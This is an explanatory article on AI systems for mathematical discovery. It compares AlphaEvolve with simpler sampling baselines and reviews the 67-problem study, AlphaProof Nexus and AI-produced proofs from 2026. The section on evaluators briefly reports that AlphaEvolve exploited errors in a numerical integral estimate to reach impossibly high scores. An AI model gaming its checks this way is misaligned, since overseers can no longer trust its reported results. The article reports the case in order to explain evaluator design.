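| 26 circles ↑ | 78 | 2.634 | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
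| Kissing number, dimension 11 ↑ | about 6,500 | 592 | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| First autocorrelation inequality ↓ | no limit | 1.5098 | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality ↑ | no limit | 0.8892 | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap ↓ | no limit | 0.3809 | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
| Sums and differences of sets ↑ | no limit | 1.1447 | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |

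Sequential sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of the nine problems and AlphaEvolve on four. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four and AlphaEvolve on two. These are strong results for methods that never favor better programs, though Gideoni and colleagues had the budget for only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem.

Sequential sampling kept up with AlphaEvolve only on the four smallest problems, which require choosing at most 78 numbers. On the other five, it fell short of the records that stood before AlphaEvolve. The clearest case is the kissing number, where it reached 438 spheres against an earlier record of 592.

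This may be partly because a large construction takes more than one program to build. Gideoni and colleagues observe that language models often write out a set of vectors directly and, at least at first, don't extend known constructions. In search mode, AlphaEvolve gives each new program the best construction so far, while sequential sampling passes on only code and scores, which it discards after ten rounds.

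Budget is another possible reason. Nobody outside DeepMind knows how much AlphaEvolve's runs on these problems cost, but Gideoni and colleagues think it was probably much more than $20. They expect their findings to hold for much larger budgets, and cite later work in which a very simple pipeline was competitive with AlphaEvolve at hundreds of dollars per experiment. But that work was about finding formal proofs, so it gives little reason to think that more sampling would take the kissing arrangement from 438 spheres to 593.

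Both sampling methods call a language model for every program they try, so their success is evidence that elaborate evolution is unnecessary but doesn't show whether the model is needed. Among these comparisons, only the global solvers remove the model, as the FunSearch team did when it replaced the model with random code changes. Skeptics have good evidence that the model was unnecessary for small geometric problems, but much less for large constructions.

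Some evidence also suggests that the search strategy matters. In *EvoX*, Liu, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) built a system that rewrites its own rules for choosing earlier programs whenever progress stalls. They compared it with OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, allowing 100 programs per run and three runs per problem. With GPT-5, the average sum for 26 circles was 2.6324 for EvoX, 2.5308 for OpenEvolve and 2.4642 for ShinkaEvolve. EvoX needed less than $1 of model calls to pass a score of 0.031 on the Heilbronn problem, while ShinkaEvolve needed $7.60 and OpenEvolve $15.40.

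These results conflict less with the sampling study than they seem to. ShinkaEvolve ran for 500 to 800 programs there, and a good strategy can save a lot of time early on without raising the final score. The model also made a large difference. When Liu and colleagues switched from GPT-5 to Gemini 3 Pro, ShinkaEvolve's average for 26 circles rose to 2.6216 and EvoX's lead over it shrank from 0.168 to 0.011. OpenEvolve hardly improved with the same switch.

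### Hints and formulations

The prompt can also skew comparisons between systems. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing gives the best-known sum, suggests larger circles in the middle and smaller ones at the edges, and recommends SciPy's optimizers, including SLSQP. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve three times with this prompt and three times with a sparse one. It reached its published record in all three runs with the standard prompt and in one with the sparse prompt.

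With only three runs of each kind, a split like this could easily be chance. But the hints don't help every method. With the same expert prompt, independent sampling fell from 2.632 to 2.626 and sequential sampling from 2.6359 to 2.621. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that Sakana AI's researchers wrote the hints to correct ShinkaEvolve's particular mistakes. In an earlier version of the study, they gave independent sampling a function that computes the best radii for given centers instead of the hints, and it matched ShinkaEvolve's record. A published score therefore reflects the hints as well as the search method, and a claim that a system needs only 150 programs is hard to interpret without the prompt.

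The *search space*, the set of candidates the problem's formulation allows, can matter even more, as with the uncertainty inequality. For a function *f* on the number line, let *A* be the distance from zero beyond which *f* is never negative, and let *B* be the same distance for its Fourier transform, which describes *f* as a mixture of waves. Under certain conditions *A* × *B* cannot be arbitrarily small, and the problem is to find its smallest possible value.

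AlphaEvolve used a formulation from a 2017 paper that builds *f* from four fixed polynomials multiplied by a bell curve, leaving only three coefficients to choose. AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both sampling methods lowered the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521, which is probably close to the best possible in so small a space. Gideoni and colleagues then allowed eight polynomials and rescaled them to reduce numerical errors. With this formulation, ShinkaEvolve and both sampling methods reached 0.3482 on the same $20 budget. Changing the formulation improved the bound by more than ten times as much as searching within the old one.

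A person had to add the four extra terms, because the evolving programs cannot alter the evaluator that defines their problem. Although adding them is not a deep idea, the need for a person to do it is good support for the skeptics' view that people supply the decisive ideas.

Gideoni and colleagues go further and suggest that, with enough budget, all methods can probably reach the best score a formulation allows. They tested this by shrinking other search spaces. When no circle could have a radius above 0.1, for instance, ShinkaEvolve and both sampling methods reached the same sum of 2.514. But shrinking the search space also makes the problem easier, so ties are to be expected. The methods reached very different scores on the larger problems in the main experiment.

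### A record that kept moving

The second autocorrelation inequality is one of those larger problems, and people overtook AlphaEvolve's first result on it. The problem concerns the *autoconvolution* of a nonnegative function, which is the function combined with a shifted mirror image of itself. The goal is to bring a ratio that measures the autoconvolution's flatness as close to 1 as possible. AlphaEvolve raised the best-known value from 0.8892 to 0.8962 in May 2025. Kravatskiy and colleagues list 0.94136 as the best human result and credit it to Jaech and Joseph (2025). That result closed more than 40 percent of the gap between AlphaEvolve's value and 1.

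AlphaEvolve later regained the record with 0.96102, using an irregular function made of 50,000 steps. ImprovEvolve's evolved program reached only 0.9512 by itself. After a person modified the program so that it could start from AlphaEvolve's function, it reached 0.96258.

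## The 67-problem study and what it shows about automated research

The comparisons so far mostly concern problems on which AlphaEvolve set a record, so they reveal little about how often the method works. In June 2025 Davis objected that DeepMind had tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 problems but had stated only the 13 where it beat the best known result. Davis asked for the rest, along with the human time, number of attempts and computing resources behind each result.

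Georgiev and colleagues met the main part of this demand in November 2025, when they published results on 67 problems, including some they had attempted only briefly. The team consisted of two DeepMind researchers and the mathematicians Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao. AlphaEvolve improved on the best known result for 23 of the problems, matched it for 36 and fell short on 8, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*. Davis had wondered whether the team tried the kissing problem only in dimension 11. The paper's table covers dimensions 1 to 11 and shows an improvement only in dimension 11. However, the paper gives costs for only a few problems.

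"Matched" covers very different outcomes, so these counts don't amount to a success rate. For the Hausdorff–Young inequality, a solved problem about Fourier transforms, the best function is a bell curve. AlphaEvolve proposed it almost at once, and the team thinks the model recognized the inequality. For Crouzeix's conjecture, then an open problem about matrices, "matched" means that AlphaEvolve looked for a counterexample and found none. That search could have settled the conjecture only by refuting it. Emiel Lorist and Felix Schwenninger settled it in August 2026. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) notes that they credit GPT-5.6 Sol Pro with exploring strategies and suggesting a lead, and say that they developed the final proof themselves.

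### What expert advice adds

Skeptics can draw much of their case from the study's own conclusions. Georgiev and colleagues write that AlphaEvolve excels at finding constructions that were already within reach of current mathematics, but that nobody had discovered because combining the right standard ideas took too much time. They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need deep new insight. They also found that it always did much better when an expert in the subject wrote the prompt.

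Difference bases are a clear example. A difference base for the numbers 1 to *n* is a set of integers whose differences include them all, so {0, 1, 4, 6} works for 1 to 6. The aim is to minimize the square of the set's size divided by *n*. The record was 2.6571, from a set of 128 integers that covers 1 to 6,166. AlphaEvolve could not beat this record unaided, but it reached 2.6390 after the team gave it code for Singer difference sets, a known algebraic construction.

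Another test used the Hardy–Littlewood maximal inequality, whose best constant has been proved to be about 1.5675. In generalizer mode, AlphaEvolve quickly reached 1.5 but got no further. Mathematicians had once conjectured that 1.5 was the best constant. When given hints based on the construction that disproved this conjecture, AlphaEvolve reached about 1.533.

The most surprising hint, which contained no mathematics to build on, concerned *Nikodym sets* in a plane over a finite field. A finite field is a number system with finitely many elements, and if it has *q* elements, the plane has *q*² points. A set is a Nikodym set if every point of the plane lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. The goal is to find small ones. When *q* is a perfect square, mathematicians know how to construct a Nikodym set that leaves out about *q*^(3/2) points of the plane. For *q* = 10,201,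 that is about a million of the plane's 104 million points.

Without hints, AlphaEvolve left out only some multiple of *q* log *q* points, and *q* log *q* is about 94,000 in the same example. The team then reran the experiment, telling AlphaEvolve only that the better size was possible. It immediately found sets that left out a fixed fraction of *q*^(3/2) points, and eventually several that matched the known result to within the same error.

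Nobody had given AlphaEvolve the idea for the construction, so this case supports the skeptics less than the difference bases do. But the team could give the size as a hint only because someone had already solved the problem, and the hint may also have helped the model recall published work. On an open problem, a user could still name an ambitious target without knowing whether it can be reached, which would take one more run.

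### What the evaluator can and cannot score

AlphaEvolve works best when the score rises gradually as a candidate improves. One of the 67 problems asks for cylinders that all touch one another. Scoring arrangements by the distances between cylinders worked better and faster than counting the touching cylinders, which would score a near miss no better than a bad arrangement.

The evaluator also has to be fast, since it runs for every program, and speed can make it easier to exploit. For the uncertainty inequality, the team wrote a quick evaluator that used rounded decimals and a slower, more reliable one that used exact fractions. On the first problem the team tried, AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and the evaluator estimated the integrals numerically. AlphaEvolve always ended up with a highly irregular function that exploited errors in the estimate to get an impossibly high score.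 The team says it would now allow only step functions with fixed step sizes.

An unexpected score can also reveal a mistake by the people who set the problem. One problem asks which pairs of coefficients make an inequality hold for every polynomial whose roots sum to zero. The team believed they knew all the valid pairs and asked AlphaEvolve to find counterexamples for the others. It found none for some of them. The team had overlooked a consequence of the roots summing to zero. They conjectured two sharper inequalities, which another mathematician later proved.

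Most of mathematics has no such score. Adamczewski (2026) points out in *OEIS Open* that the vast majority of open problems ask for a proof of a general statement, which a program cannot check by examining one object. Even when an object would settle the question, a search for it will fail if none exists. Choosing a fruitful question or finding a good definition is harder still to score, and researchers may need years to tell whether they chose well.

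### Constructions that work for infinitely many primes

The best evidence against calling this work "numerical optimization" comes from *Kakeya sets*, which contain a line in every direction, and the aim is again to make them small. Georgiev and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve in generalizer mode and tested each program on many large primes *p*. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a set with *p*³/4 + 7*p*²/8 − 1/8 points for every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. For *p* = 5, this is 53 of the 125 points.

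Tests on a finite list of primes could not prove a formula for all primes. Deep Think, a Gemini system for mathematical reasoning, derived the formula and a proof. AlphaProof, another DeepMind system, then translated the proof into Lean, a language that lets a program check every step. In four dimensions, Deep Think's proof involved elliptic curves and was too difficult for AlphaProof, so the team checked it by hand. They also checked the five-dimensional proof by hand.

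The Kakeya results are incremental, though not numerical. The earlier three-dimensional bound had the same first two terms, and AlphaEvolve improved only the remainder, which was at most a multiple of *p*. In four and five dimensions it also matched the two leading terms and refined the later ones, which the earlier paper had not tried to optimize. After a change of variables, the four-dimensional set matches the published one outside a three-dimensional subspace. The team did not give AlphaEvolve the earlier paper, though it may have been in the model's training data.

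Two other constructions led to papers by Tao. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve built Nikodym sets from complicated surfaces that Deep Think could not easily analyze. The researchers used these sets as a starting point, substituting simpler surfaces and adding probabilistic ideas. Their construction was better than AlphaEvolve's and improved the best known bound in every dimension from three up.

AlphaEvolve contributed more to the second paper, on the *arithmetic Kakeya* problem. For two random numbers *X* and *Y*, the problem is to find how large the entropy (uncertainty) of *X* − *Y* can be relative to the largest of the entropies of *X*, *Y*, *X* + *Y* and *X* + 2*Y*. The maximum ratio was known to be between 1.61226 and 1.75, and AlphaEvolve raised the lower bound to 1.668, closing about 40 percent of the gap. In a version without *X* + 2*Y*, it improved the record only in the eighth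 decimal place.

The team then asked for one program to handle hundreds of such combinations. The distributions this numerical search found looked like bell curves on a grid. They inspired a mathematician to prove that, for a whole family of combinations, the factor approaches 2 at a logarithmic rate as the numbers in the combination grow.

Quanta Magazine describes a similar case from outside the study. Ellenberg and four other mathematicians used AlphaEvolve to search for pairs of permutations with a large *d*-invariant, and it produced about 50 lines of code. Ellenberg noticed that the program shrank to about five lines when the number of permuted items was a power of 2. The group studied those cases and found high-dimensional cubes that nobody had asked for or expected.

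The choice of language model mattered more for some problems than for others. Georgiev and colleagues beat the earlier record for the first autocorrelation inequality with a few dollars' worth of calls to a cheap model, but the same model never found the most elaborate constructions for Nikodym sets.

### Breadth as the advance

Georgiev and colleagues consider breadth the new feature of their work, which they call "constructive mathematics at scale". Gómez-Serrano told Quanta Magazine that an expert might have obtained any one of the results in a few months. The team, who were not experts in many of the fields, got comparable results in a day or two.

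This is a reasonable reply to the complaint about small gains, since a method that makes modest progress on 23 problems saves a lot of work. It is a weaker defense of AlphaEvolve in particular, because simple sampling also needs only a prompt and an evaluator from a person, and it did about as well on the smaller problems. The reply is also in tension with the finding that experts got much better results. Tao, who is enthusiastic about these tools, warns of "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures" in AI mathematics generally.

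### Engineering gains at Google

A 1 percent improvement is worth far more in a data center than in a table of bounds. Davis calls AlphaEvolve's first practical results impressive: a better way to divide up matrix multiplications, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent, and a scheduling method that improved the use of data-center resources by 0.7 percent.

Gemini models write AlphaEvolve's programs, so the first result is a case of AI speeding up its own development. But it is a single saving of 1 percent. Savings would compound only if AlphaEvolve kept finding new ones, and the hardware limits how fast each routine can run.

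Davis also wrote in 2025 that there was "zero evidence" that AlphaEvolve would be useful for science outside mathematics, but there is now some. In a May 2026 review, *How our Gemini-powered coding agent is scaling impact across fields*, DeepMind's AlphaEvolve team reports 30 percent fewer errors in detecting genetic variants and quantum circuits with one-tenth the error of earlier ones. On a power-grid problem, AlphaEvolve raised the share of cases in which a neural network found a workable solution from 14 to over 88 percent. It also proposed a circuit design for Google's next generation of AI chips and took two days to find better rules for managing cached data, a job that had previously taken people months.

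These results extend AlphaEvolve's range well beyond mathematical bounds, but each task still has a measurable outcome, such as an error rate or a running time. The results show that AI can automate the part of research that improves a measured quantity, which is a large part of engineering. The review does not list failed attempts, so readers cannot tell from it how often a new task yields a gain.

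### From scores to proofs

Proof checkers extend automatic evaluation to general theorems. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes AlphaProof Nexus, a DeepMind system. A user writes a theorem in Lean and leaves a placeholder for the proof. The model drafts a proof, Lean reports the errors, and the model revises until Lean accepts every step and no placeholder remains.

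Lean either accepts a proof or rejects it, so an evolutionary search has no gradual score to follow. The full version of AlphaProof Nexus therefore uses a cheaper model to compare unfinished proofs for plausibility, clarity and novelty. It ranks them with the rating system used in chess, and highly rated ones are more likely to guide later attempts. The full version can also pass smaller steps to AlphaProof.

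The full version solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by Paul Erdős and collaborators, for a few hundred dollars each. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). The team then tried a basic version, with only the language model and Lean, on those nine Erdős problems, and it solved all of them. The team compared costs on six of the nine, and the full version was two to five times cheaper on two and about twice as expensive on the other four. The basic version solved none of the nine with smaller models.

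In later work, as with code evolution, a strong model and a reliable check seem to matter more than an elaborate search. Adamczewski gave a minimal agent the same 492 conjectures, and it resolved 147 with Claude Opus 4.8 at a similar cost per solution. That model was about three months newer than the one in AlphaProof Nexus, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the simpler design. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) used the same model for both methods on five of the Erdős problems, and their simple loop was more cost-effective than the full AlphaProof Nexus. They also found that a simple loop needs efficient access to Lean to work well.

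Like a loose evaluator, Lean can accept an answer to the wrong problem, because it checks a proof against a formal statement that may not match what the mathematician meant. Moalla and colleagues got a short disproof of a formal version of the Poincaré conjecture that omitted a hypothesis. Lean also cannot check whether a result is important. Adamczewski thinks most of the OEIS conjectures had received little attention, and one prolific mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, had proposed 37 percent of them.

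### The major proofs of 2026

AI systems later proved results on well-known problems. In May 2026, a general-purpose reasoning model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI said it had not trained the model specifically for mathematics or built it to search through proof strategies. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid motion, using roughly 10,000 agents at a cost of millions of dollars.

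In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The company announced the proof in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. VP ≠ VNP means that no method using polynomially many additions and multiplications can compute the permanent of a matrix. Both results come with proofs in Lean.

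These proofs refute any forecast that AI would stay limited to numerical search. VP ≠ VNP is a statement about every possible method of calculation, so no single construction could prove it. The local smoothing conjecture implies the Kakeya conjecture for ordinary space in every dimension. In the 67-problem study, AlphaEvolve had worked on the three-dimensional version only by searching for small sets. Georgiev and colleagues thought it could not prove the opposite bound, which limits how small any such set can be.

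The later proofs do not change how FunSearch and AlphaEvolve obtained their bounds. The arrangement of 593 spheres came from a numerical search guided by a human-written penalty, and a different system's proof of VP ≠ VNP is not evidence that AlphaEvolve understood the geometry.
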